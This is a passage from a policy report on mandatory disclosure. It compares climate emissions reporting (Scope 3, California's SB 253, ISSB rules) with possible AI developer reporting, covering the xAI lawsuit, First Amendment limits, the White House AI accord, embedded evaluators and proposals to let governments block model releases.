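### The challenge to an AI reporting law

The closest AI case concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

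On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general replied in July that the law gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, which he called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal still appears to be undecided in early December 2026.

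The November climate ruling probably helps California here. A summary of training data describes the developer's own product and requires no prediction, so it looks more like a Scope 1 figure than a climate risk report. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports transparency. Its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems.

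The trade-secret claim has no real equivalent in the climate cases, since a company's annual emissions total reveals little that a rival could use. xAI argues that the state is taking its property without compensation. LawAI, a research institute, notes that this kind of claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released before the legislature passed it, which could help xAI. A law that applied only to future models would be easier to defend.

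Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad appeal ruling could threaten other AI transparency laws, including ones that states have yet to pass. xAI and the US Justice Department have also challenged Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

### Which AI reports would count as facts

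No court appears to have ruled on whether a state can make developers report harm that happens after release, so the classification below is an inference from the climate ruling and related cases. It covers six kinds of report that a state might ask Merrow for.

| Report | Closest comparison | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for a model on sale | Drug prices | Facts about Merrow's own product, which others could check by rerunning the tests |
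| Number of customers suspended for misuse | Scope 1 emissions | Facts about Merrow's own conduct, from its own records |
| Share of revenue from high-risk uses | Scope 1 emissions, with some doubt | The sales are Merrow's, but it may dispute the state's label, as companies disputed "conflict free" |
| Notice of a death after a customer used the model | Between Scope 1 and Scope 3 | The death is a fact, but it happened elsewhere and the cause may be in dispute |
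| Estimate of applicants wrongly rejected by all recruiters | Scope 3 emissions | Other companies hold the data, and Merrow would have to extrapolate |
| Chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe | SB 261 | A prediction on a contested subject |

The two reports at the bottom are the hardest to defend, and outsiders would learn the most about downstream risk from them. A legislature could reduce the danger by asking for counts and records instead of estimates and forecasts, but it would then learn how many customers Merrow suspended and not whether Merrow thinks its model is safe.

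It is unclear how the First Amendment applies to safety frameworks. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so the company describes its own policy and the state prescribes less of the content than it did in SB 261. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, even though those were the companies' own policies. Developers would argue that what counts as an acceptable risk of catastrophe is just as contested. The state would answer, more persuasively it seems, that a threshold for how much a model can help someone make nerve agents is closer to an engineering tolerance than to a position in a public debate.

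Sending the reports only to officials may not avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a California law that made online businesses assess risks to children and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The court saw no reason why confidentiality would exempt the requirement from the First Amendment, and found the requirement probably invalid. A requirement to summarize risks from models that a developer uses only internally might be especially open to challenge, because customers can't buy those models, so the link to a sale is weak.

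A state would have two better arguments for requiring AI reports than California had for requiring Scope 3 reports. Preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as any, and the alternatives to company reports are worse. California could estimate a company's supply-chain emissions from public averages, but nobody outside an AI company can estimate how often people ask its private model for help with a weapon. But the state would also need evidence that reporting reduces harm, and there are no studies yet for AI like those that supported Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

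The First Amendment binds only American governments. If the Ninth Circuit's reasoning holds, the EU's AI Office could receive a developer's judgement of its model's risks, but California, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters, could not demand the same document.

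## The view that disclosure is too weak an instrument

The SEC now objects to its own climate rule partly because reporting puts pressure on companies to change what they do. Other critics doubt that the pressure is strong enough. They have seen climate disclosure improve for years while investors rarely managed to use it to make a company cut its emissions. They expect AI reports to do no better unless someone who reads them has the power to act.

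### How a report could change conduct

Supporters of disclosure rely on a chain of events, because a report cannot itself cut emissions or fix a model. A company publishes a report, and someone with power over the company, such as a lender, a customer or an official, learns something from it. That reader reacts by charging more for a loan, voting against a director, buying elsewhere or opening an investigation. The company then changes its conduct because that is now better for it than living with the reaction. Sometimes a company makes changes before it publishes, either because it expects a reaction or because its managers had never seen the figures before.

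Whether the company responds depends partly on how much money is at stake. Suppose a power company earns $200 million a year from a coal plant that emits 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It reports the emissions, and its lenders respond by charging an extra tenth of a percentage point on its $10 billion of debt. That costs it $10 million a year, so it is still $190 million better off keeping the plant open. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would cost it $300 million. If it couldn't pass the tax on to its customers, it would close the plant, whether or not any investor read its report. The lenders' $10 million might still be enough to make the company repair leaking gas pipes for $2 million.

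Nadia Ameli and co-authors made an academic version of this argument in *Climate finance and disclosure for institutional investors* (2020). They traced the TCFD's approach to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors can know. If the theory held, publishing climate risks would make risky assets cheaper and move money elsewhere. Drawing on economic theory and a survey of institutional investors, they concluded that transparency can correct some habits and prices but is far from enough to redirect capital by itself. Even accurate prices would not solve the problem, since a coal mine can be correctly priced and still profitable if people elsewhere bear the cost of the warming it causes.

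### What climate investors could do

The first steps of climate disclosure went fairly well. Companies published more, and large investors read what they published. Critics think the trouble came later, when investors tried to react and companies had to respond.

Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes (2026), in *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?*, describe five workshops they ran in late 2025 in New York, Amsterdam, London and Singapore. Participants came from more than 60 pension funds, fund managers and other investors, with combined assets of $40 to $50 trillion. The London School of Economics and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, paid for the project. The researchers say that for about five years investors had relied on a theory that disclosure leads companies to set net zero targets and then cut emissions to meet them. They conclude that the theory "has proved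 flawed".

Fund managers who read a company's climate report often had no instructions from clients to act on it. They invest other people's money under contracts called mandates, and some clients want climate action while others oppose it. Managers at the workshops complained that pension funds speak in favor of climate action but seldom write it into their mandates.

Investors also tried acting together through coalitions such as Climate Action 100+, which presses the biggest corporate emitters to change. Participants credited these groups with getting climate onto boards' agendas and improving disclosure, but said they were now losing momentum. Some complained of free-riding. If one pension fund pays staff to argue with an oil company for three years, every other shareholder benefits for free. Others mentioned the time it took, and American investors in particular worried about legal and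 political trouble.

Where investors did react, boards refused strategies that they thought would lose money. Gosling and colleagues found that investors had persuaded companies to disclose more and set targets, but had not reduced emissions much. Some investors then turned to improving their own figures. A fund can halve the financed emissions in its next climate report by selling its steel shares to another fund, even though the steelworks emits as much as before.

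Gosling and colleagues think governments have to lead by making clean production profitable, and that investors can only add to what governments do. Yet of 127 investors that had published climate targets under two leading frameworks by the end of 2024, only five mentioned trying to influence public policy. The mood was better in Singapore, where investors described governments, regulators and companies working on the problem together.

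Reducing methane leaks is the main success in the workshop report. Oil and gas companies can do it cheaply without changing their business, and outsiders can check the results by satellite. Investors pressed the large producers, some of which made commitments. Investors also lobbied for the stricter methane rules that followed in the United States and Europe.

Most people at the workshops ran responsible investment for their firms and had more reason than others to defend what investors had achieved, so their doubts deserve some weight. But these doubts are opinions rather than measurements, and some studies have found that emissions fell under mandatory reporting.

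### The Glasgow alliance

The largest attempt to organise the readers of climate reports was the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), an umbrella group for banks, insurers and fund managers. It started in 2021, and by the Glasgow climate conference that November its members had more than $130 trillion in assets. They promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050.

The alliance broke up within four years. Its insurers' group closed in 2024. The six largest American banks left its banking group around the turn of 2025, and that group shut in October 2025. *Fixing the Broken Governance Chain* (Salsabila, Straub and Marquardt, 2025), a study for the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, found that GFANZ and similar initiatives had largely failed to turn pledges into real emissions cuts. It attributes this to pressure from people with an interest in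 the status quo. Members with stronger commitments also questioned the credibility of an alliance whose other members still financed fossil fuels.

Salsabila and colleagues point out that even a willing bank has limited power, because it doesn't run the companies it lends to and its own shareholders judge it on short-term returns. They want such alliances to expel members that fail to act and to push for their voluntary standards to become law.

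GFANZ was a test of voluntary promises more than of disclosure. A member could have had excellent information about every borrower and still left when American politicians turned hostile. GFANZ's failure matters here because a disclosure law written for investors depends on their willingness to act even when that is unpopular.

### Where the chain could break for AI

Critics of AI disclosure can argue that a report may not lead anyone to act. Suppose Merrow publishes its figure of 20,000 wrongly rejected job applicants. Individual applicants still don't know whether they were wrongly rejected. The recruiters bought the model to save time and may not mind errors that don't affect them. Investors see that revenue hasn't changed. With little pressure from any of these groups, Merrow can publish a similar figure the following year.

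Reports on catastrophic risk have more attentive readers, but most of them can't do much in response. Investors who learned from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research could do little more than refuse to buy the shares, and no American law appears to let an official slow the research for that reason.

California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but if the framework permits a risky release, the developer can describe the risk accurately and still release the model. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

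Competition also weakens the response. A developer that holds back a model for three months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even managers who take a warning seriously have a reason to release on schedule.

The criticism applies more strongly to reports for investors than to reports for governments. A state that learns something alarming can pass a law, but a pension fund can't. There are also only about five frontier developers, so a small office could read everything they send. Critics respond that a government should have the power to intervene before it receives an alarming report, because developers may release two more models before a law passes.

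### Auditors under the White House Accord

Some critics want people outside the company to check what it does, whether or not it publishes anything. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, takes this approach. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

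*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

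The accord therefore makes the company's own directors the readers. Unlike most readers of a public report, directors can order a change, but they also answer to shareholders who want the next model released. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

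| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls audited by the firm that designed them, or exclude the most dangerous abilities from the audit, and still keep its promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord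 does leave these terms undefined.

Illinois will make outside audits compulsory for large developers from 2028, so there a company can't simply drop the idea when it becomes inconvenient.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An auditor who visits once a year may miss a problem that appears in March and reaches customers in April. Some developers have therefore let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within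 an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators can look for what a developer left out of its reports, and METR has already corrected one that Anthropic published. But they have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR's staff have access because Anthropic allowed it. They can tell the public about a problem but can't order anyone to fix it, so they improve the report but don't change the rest of the chain.

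### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency", according to Quartz (2026), and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which must meet binding safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

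In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the power to block a model's release also cover its training. He would require developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this proposal as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Amodei opposes a general pause.

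With a power to block, an official who saw a dangerous test result could issue an order instead of relying on investors to care about it or customers to understand it. The proposal comes from the head of Anthropic, a company that the law would regulate. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But a government could also use the power against Anthropic, so it would be an odd plan to propose purely for advantage.

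The power would have little effect without people to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined another plan, which would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The centre's influence would therefore depend on having enough staff to keep up with every new model. The institute also questioned building a private industry of assessors from nothing when a government team might be faster and more independent.

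### Whether standards have to come first

Supporters of disclosure standards reply that an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous if it can guide a beginner through half the steps of making a toxin, and another sets the threshold at nine-tenths. If each has a model that manages seven-tenths, the first developer adds safeguards and the second doesn't, and an honest auditor could certify that both followed their own rules. The accord's timetable has the same weakness, since the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will check.

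Climate reporters spent most of a decade agreeing on common rules, and many governments are only now starting to require assurance. Even the tougher measures that critics prefer depend on this kind of measurement and checking. A government can't tax emissions that nobody has measured, and investors made some progress on methane partly because satellites could show who was leaking it.

However, the history doesn't show that companies must report to investors before governments can act. The EU started its carbon market in 2005, ten years before the G20 asked about climate disclosure. Power stations and factories in the market had to submit independently verified emissions figures, because officials needed a figure to base the charge on. Officials wrote the measurement rules and the penalties together.

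AI regulators could do the same. Anthropic's June plan calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and secure them funding and access to models. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest, and list in every report what they did not examine. An official could then see that one developer's auditor had tested whether the model would help users with toxins and another's had not.

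## Should a company report emissions it does not control?

The EU's carbon market charges a power station only for emissions from its own chimneys, which the operator can measure. Scope 3 covers emissions that others produce along a company's value chain, and regulators have tried several compromises to make those figures easier to produce.

### The fifteen categories

The rules for Scope 3 come from a 2011 standard in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute, a research group, publishes with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. The standard divides these emissions into eight upstream categories, which mostly cover what a company buys, and seven downstream ones, which mostly cover what it sells. A company counts each tonne in only one category.

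The table applies them to Tarn, an invented carmaker that sells a million petrol cars a year. In July 2026, staff at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the agency that runs the state's emissions reporting law, proposed making some categories compulsory from 2027. The last column shows which ones, as listed in Jones Day's *SB 253's 2027 Rules Take Shape* (2026).

| | Category | Tarn's emissions | Compulsory in CARB's plan |
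|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchased goods and services | Making the steel, tyres and seats it buys | Yes |
| 2 | Capital goods | Making its robots | No |
| 3 | Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extracting and delivering the gas its paint shop burns | Yes |
| 4 | Upstream transport and distribution | Lorries bringing parts to the factory | No |
| 5 | Waste from operations | Treating scrap and paint sludge | Yes |
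| 6 | Business travel | Sales staff's flights | Yes |
| 7 | Employee commuting | Workers' journeys to the factory | Yes |
| 8 | Upstream leased assets | Running a warehouse it rents | No |
| 9 | Downstream transport and distribution | Car transporters that dealers pay for | No |
| 10 | Processing of sold products | A boatbuilder adapting engines Tarn sells it | No |
| 11 | Use of sold products | Petrol that drivers burn | No |
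| 12 | End-of-life treatment | Scrapping old cars | No |
| 13 | Downstream leased assets | Running an office block it owns and lets | No |
| 14 | Franchises | Running dealerships under its name | No |
| 15 | Investments | Its stake in a battery maker | No |

### Activity times emission factor

Almost every Scope 3 figure comes from the same multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

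The activity is a quantity such as kilometres driven or tonnes of steel bought, and the emission factor is the greenhouse gas released per unit of that activity. If Tarn's 10,000 employees each drive 20 km a day on 220 days a year, they cover 44 million km. At 0.15 kg of carbon dioxide per kilometre, their commuting emits 6,600 tonnes. Tarn would probably get the distance from a staff survey and the factor from a published table.

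The reported figure depends heavily on where the data comes from. Suppose Tarn buys 900,000 tonnes of steel. If it uses an industry average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, it reports 1.8 million tonnes. If its supplier melts scrap in electric furnaces and can show that it emits only 0.7 tonnes per tonne of steel, Tarn reports 630,000 tonnes. The supplier's number is primary data, meaning data from the activity itself, and the industry average is secondary data.

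A company that doesn't know the weight of what it bought can estimate the emissions by multiplying its spending by average emissions per dollar. At $1,000 a tonne, Tarn's steel costs $900 million, and a factor of 2 kg per dollar again gives 1.8 million tonnes of emissions. If the price rises to $1,200 and Tarn doesn't adjust the factor, it will report 2.16 million tonnes for the same amount of steel.

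For category 11, a company counts each year the expected lifetime emissions of everything it sold that year. Tarn therefore has to forecast how far people will drive its cars. They emit 150 grams per kilometre in its tests, but the European Commission found in 2024, from on-board fuel meter data, that new petrol and diesel cars emitted about a fifth more on the road than in official tests.

| Lifetime distance per car | Emissions per km | Total for a million cars |
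|---|---|---|
| 150,000 km | 150 g (test) | 22.5 million tonnes |
| 200,000 km | 150 g (test) | 30 million tonnes |
| 200,000 km | 180 g (on the road) | 36 million tonnes |
| 250,000 km | 150 g (test) | 37.5 million tonnes |

All four rows describe the same million cars. If Tarn changed its assumption from 200,000 km to 150,000 km, it could report a 25% cut without changing the cars. The last row has a different problem, which is that a more durable car raises Tarn's total even though it may spare its owner from buying another.

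### The same tonne in several reports

Other companies also report Tarn's 30 million tonnes. The oil company that sold the petrol reports them as emissions from the use of its product. If a taxi firm bought some of the cars, it reports the emissions from driving them as Scope 1. A bank that lends to Tarn may count a share under category 15.

The standard allows this overlap on purpose. Two companies following the same rules shouldn't both report the same tonne as Scope 1, so Scope 1 figures can be added across companies. Scope 3 is meant to show each company the emissions it might influence. Tarn can build a more efficient engine, the oil company can blend in cleaner fuel, and the driver can take the train. Any of them could cut the same tonne, so it can appear in more than one company's report.

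This makes Scope 3 useless for calculating an economy's total emissions. If Tarn, the oil company and the drivers all reported the cars' emissions, their reports would add up to 90 million tonnes, although the cars emitted only 30 million. A pension fund that owns shares in both Tarn and the oil company also double-counts some emissions when it adds up its portfolio.

### What supporters want the figure for

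Supporters of Scope 3 reporting first argue that these emissions are large. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data through an annual company questionnaire, estimated in a 2022 technical note that Scope 3 makes up about 75% of the average company's emissions. Tarn's share would be higher. If its factories and purchased energy account for 500,000 tonnes, the petrol its customers burn accounts for 60 times as much.

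Leaving out Scope 3 would also reward outsourcing. Suppose 200,000 of those 500,000 tonnes come from a foundry, and Tarn sells it to a contractor and then buys the same castings from the new owner. Tarn's Scope 1 and 2 emissions fall by 40%, but the same amount of carbon dioxide still enters the air. A report that included Scope 3 would count those tonnes under purchased goods.

Investors also have a financial reason to ask about emissions a company does not control. A carbon price of $50 a tonne would add $1,500 to the cost of running one of Tarn's cars over its life. Drivers would pay this rather than Tarn, but some of them would buy an electric car from another company instead. An investor who compared carmakers on factory emissions alone would miss almost all of this risk.

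Supporters also argue that a company can influence emissions it doesn't control. Tarn doesn't decide how far people drive, but its engineers decide how much fuel the engine needs. If they cut emissions from 150 to 135 grams per kilometre, they would save 3 million tonnes over the cars' lifetimes, six times what Tarn's factories and purchased energy emit in a year. The argument is much weaker for employees' commuting, since Tarn can run a bus but can't choose where its workers live.

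### Why companies object

According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the US Chamber of Commerce argued at a court hearing in January 2026 that California's law in effect makes companies take responsibility for emissions that belong to the firms they do business with. Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) notes that the judges kept returning to Scope 3 and asked both sides about the burden of reporting it.

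Much of that burden may fall on companies the law doesn't cover. A dairy farm with 300 cows is far below any reporting threshold, but the cheese company that buys its milk may have to report the cows' emissions. The farmer then gets a questionnaire from the cheese company, and perhaps different ones from a supermarket and a bank.

Poor data can also defeat the purpose of reporting. If Tarn uses an industry average for steel, switching to a cleaner supplier does not lower its reported emissions, so reporting gives it no reason to switch. Opponents add that a total like 30,000,000 tonnes looks measured even though it rests on a guess about driving habits.

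How much the data objection matters depends on how the figures are used. Even under the lowest assumption in the table, Tarn's cars emit 45 times as much as its factories and purchased energy, so the existing data are good enough to show where the problem is. But a rival carmaker reporting 25 million tonnes for a million cars might have better engines or just a shorter forecast, and an investor choosing between the two could easily pick the wrong one.

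### How far the figures diverge

Reported and recalculated emissions can differ enough to affect such choices. Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, recalculated carmakers' figures in 2022 and estimated that their real emissions were, on average, about 50% higher than reported. Much of the difference came from assumptions about mileage and fuel use like those in Tarn's table. The group campaigns for cleaner transport and chose its own assumptions, so its result is better evidence that assumptions affect the totals than that its own totals are right.

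In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (2021), Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll corrected the reported emissions of 56 large technology companies for three problems. Some companies gave CDP a different figure from the one in their own reports for the same year, some counted only part of a category, and some left out categories altogether. Klaaßen and Stoll filled the gaps using data from comparable companies and concluded that the corporate reports had omitted about half of the total, or roughly 390 million tonnes, which is about as much as Australia emits in a year. The omitted amount is an estimate, but finding the conflicting figures required no modelling because the companies had published both.

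Most investors buy emissions figures from data vendors instead of reading companies' reports. In *Scope 3 emissions* (2023), Quyen Nguyen, Ivan Diaz-Rainey and colleagues compared the totals from three of the largest vendors, Bloomberg, Refinitiv and ISS. The totals diverged considerably, and those from ISS were furthest from the others because it replaces companies' reported Scope 3 figures with its own model's estimates. Two funds holding the same shares could therefore publish quite different footprints if they bought data from different vendors.

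Nguyen and colleagues found that companies reported minor categories such as business travel more often than major ones such as the use of their products. They then used machine learning to estimate emissions for companies that don't report. This improved predictions of total Scope 3 emissions by up to 6%, and by up to 25% when the model predicted each category separately. Upstream emissions were easier to predict than downstream ones. Better modelling would therefore help, but least with downstream emissions, which make up most of the total for a carmaker or an oil company.

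### The SEC and the ISSB

The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required a company to report its Scope 3 emissions if they were material to investors or if the company had set an emissions target that included them. It exempted smaller listed companies and gave the others an extra year to comply. The SEC received more than 24,000 comment letters on the whole proposal, many of them about Scope 3. When it adopted its final rule in March 2024, it dropped the Scope 3 requirement, even for companies that had published Scope 3 targets, citing the cost and doubts about the reliability of the data.

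The ISSB kept the requirement that companies report their Scope 3 emissions where they are material. Under IFRS S2, a company considers all fifteen Scope 3 categories and says which ones its figure includes.

In December 2025 the ISSB narrowed the reporting requirement for category 15, the emissions category that matters most to banks. A bank may report only the financed emissions from its loans and investments, and leave out emissions linked to derivatives, to share and bond sales it arranges for others, and to the insurance it sells. Agreed methods exist for loans, but it is much harder to work out what share of an oil company's emissions belongs to a bank that spent one week helping it sell bonds. The change applies from 1 January 2027, and companies can use it earlier.

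### California's law and its first deadline

SB 253 is the most ambitious American attempt to make companies report emissions they do not control. The law, as amended in 2025 (Counsel Stack, *§ 38532*), applies to American companies with revenue above $1 billion and covers their emissions worldwide. They must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. An independent firm must give limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030, when limited assurance on Scope 3 also begins. A parent company can file one report for its whole group.

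The timetable slipped. CARB was supposed to finish the regulations by July 2025, but its board approved the first set on 26 February 2026, with a deadline of 10 August for reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions. CARB then withdrew the regulation it had submitted for approval and, on 24 June, moved the deadline to 10 November, according to Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB Defers First Year Reporting Deadline to November 10* (2026). According to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), the regulation took effect on 12 October, which left companies 29 days before the deadline.

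The Ninth Circuit's ruling on 9 November left the law's Scope 1 and 2 requirements in place, so the reports were still due the next day.

CARB made the first reporting deadline easy to meet. In *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), it told companies they could submit figures they had already published elsewhere, with or without assurance. Companies that by 5 December 2024 had neither collected emissions data nor planned to didn't have to report, even if they had billions of dollars in revenue. CARB asked them to send a statement on company letterhead instead, and several had done so by September.

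CARB appears not to have published a count of reports and letters by early December 2026, so it isn't clear how many of the roughly 2,000 companies the law covers sent figures. The statute gives CARB 90 days after receiving a report to post it on a public website, so the deadline for posting a report filed on the last day is 8 February 2027.

Scope 3 reporting in California is on hold after the ruling. SB 253 has a severability clause, which makes the trial court more likely to let the rest of the law stand but doesn't guarantee it. Morrison Foerster notes that the legislature may also try again with a new bill in 2027.

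### A standard under revision

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is changing. Its publishers began collecting comments on their corporate standards in late 2022 and set up working groups to rewrite them. In October 2025 they released a draft on Scope 2 for consultation. It would tighten the rules for companies that claim to run on clean electricity, for example by requiring them to match their purchases to their use hour by hour.

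The group working on Scope 3 has favoured requiring companies to report at least 95% of their Scope 3 emissions, with separate totals for figures based on specific data and those based on averages. If the publishers adopt the 95% rule, Tarn could no longer leave out the emissions from its customers' petrol and still follow the standard.

Laws that refer to the Protocol then have to specify a version. CARB's staff want to write the 2015 guidance on Scope 2 into their regulation, because California administrative law doesn't let an agency adopt an outside body's future changes automatically. Jones Day points out that a company reporting in California and under a regime that adopts the new guidance could have to calculate its Scope 2 emissions two ways for the same year. SB 253 lets CARB consider replacing the Protocol with another recognised standard, but only from 2033.

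### The devices that came out of the dispute

Neither side won outright. Regulators kept looking for ways to ask for Scope 3 figures without asking for more than companies could deliver, and settled on five main ones: phasing in the requirements, allowing estimates, protecting companies from liability, setting size thresholds and labelling data quality.

**Phasing.** The ISSB and the SEC gave companies an extra year before their first Scope 3 figure. CARB also considered other ways to phase in reporting and presented three options at a workshop in March 2026, according to Fenwick's *Key Takeaways from the CARB March 23 Public Workshop* (2026). One would have started with all fifteen categories and let companies leave out minor ones with an explanation. Another, described in JD Supra's *CARB Previews Proposed Regulations for Scope 3 Emissions Reporting*, would have started with the transport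 and industrial sectors and would probably have included a carmaker in the first round.

CARB's staff chose the remaining option, which starts with five categories for every company. According to Deloitte's *California Air Resources Board Hosts Second Workshop*, CARB considers these the five that companies report most often. Given what Nguyen and colleagues found, they are probably also the easy ones. If Tarn's purchased goods came to 6 million tonnes and the other four categories to 200,000, it would have to report 6.2 million tonnes, while reporting the 30 million from its customers' petrol would be voluntary. Staff wouldn't commit to a date for adding the remaining categories, although investors and public interest groups asked for one, which makes the phase-in hard to distinguish from an exemption.

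SB 253 and IFRS S2 both allow estimates. SB 253 accepts industry averages and proxy data, and CARB's staff confirmed that a company needn't get figures from each supplier. IFRS S2 requires companies to use reasonable and supportable information that they can get without undue cost or effort. A company can therefore always produce an estimate, and suppliers such as farmers may not have to fill out a questionnaire.

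The more a rule relies on averages, the less it reveals about a particular company. Letting companies use averages also weakened California's case in court, because the judges objected to the inaccuracy of such estimates. Requiring measurements from every supplier would have produced better data, but the state would have had to defend a much larger burden on companies.

Companies worry that a good-faith estimate will turn out wrong and bring a lawsuit. The SEC's 2022 proposal included a safe harbour, under which a Scope 3 figure wouldn't count as fraudulent unless the company had no reasonable basis for it or gave it in bad faith. SB 253 uses a similar test for its fines. It also limits Scope 3 penalties between 2027 and 2030 to companies that don't file at all, and caps all penalties at $500,000 a year, which is 0.05% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Australia lets only the government's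 regulator, not private investors, sue over most Scope 3 statements for the first three years of its regime.

These protections probably encourage companies to publish more, but they also cover companies that choose convenient assumptions. Tarn could assume a lifetime of 150,000 km, cite a study that supports it, and be protected. Before 2030, it could file a much less reliable figure in California and face no penalty under SB 253.

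Rules usually exempt smaller companies, which emit less and have fewer staff to do the counting. But Scope 3 reporting still affects them, because a large company needs information from its small suppliers. When EU legislators cut back their reporting directive, they tried to limit this burden by letting suppliers with up to 1,000 employees refuse a reporting company's request for more sustainability information than a simple voluntary standard covers. The large company must then fill the gap with estimates, which lowers the quality of its report.

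Regulators can instead accept weak figures and require companies to say how weak they are. For each category, CARB's staff would have a company report its method, the types of data it used and the percentage of emissions it calculated from primary data. A company could omit a source or a whole category if the omission wouldn't be expected to influence readers' decisions, but it would have to explain why and, where possible, estimate the missing tonnes. IFRS S2 also requires companies to disclose how far they relied on primary data and on verified data. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, an industry group, already gives banks a simple version, which scores the data behind financed emissions from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

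This kind of label works well for steel. If Tarn reports 1.8 million tonnes with 0% primary data and a rival reports 1.5 million with 90%, an investor can see that only the rival has used data from its suppliers. The label works less well for petrol, because the weakest input is the distance each car will travel in its lifetime, which nobody can measure on the day of sale. Tarn knows exactly how many cars it sold and has test results for every model, so it could still claim that nearly all its inputs are primary. To judge the petrol total, a reader would need the assumed distance and the totals that other plausible distances would give.

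## Can AI developers report harm done through their customers?

Tarn knows how much its cars emit per mile but has to guess how far people will drive them. Merrow, by contrast, can read much of what people type into its model but rarely finds out whether they use its output to hurt anyone. Legislators who copied the Scope 3 rules would therefore be asking AI developers for the facts those companies are least likely to have.

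### How far the comparison with Scope 3 goes

Companies report Scope 3 emissions in tonnes. AI harms have no common unit, so a developer would have to report each kind separately and would still have to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose the 20,000 job applicants whom Merrow's model wrongly rejected had applied through 40 recruiters. Merrow could report 20,000 incidents, or 40, or one, since a single flaw in the model caused all the rejections. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how regulators and public databases define and report AI incidents, and lists what counts as one incident among the questions still unsettled.

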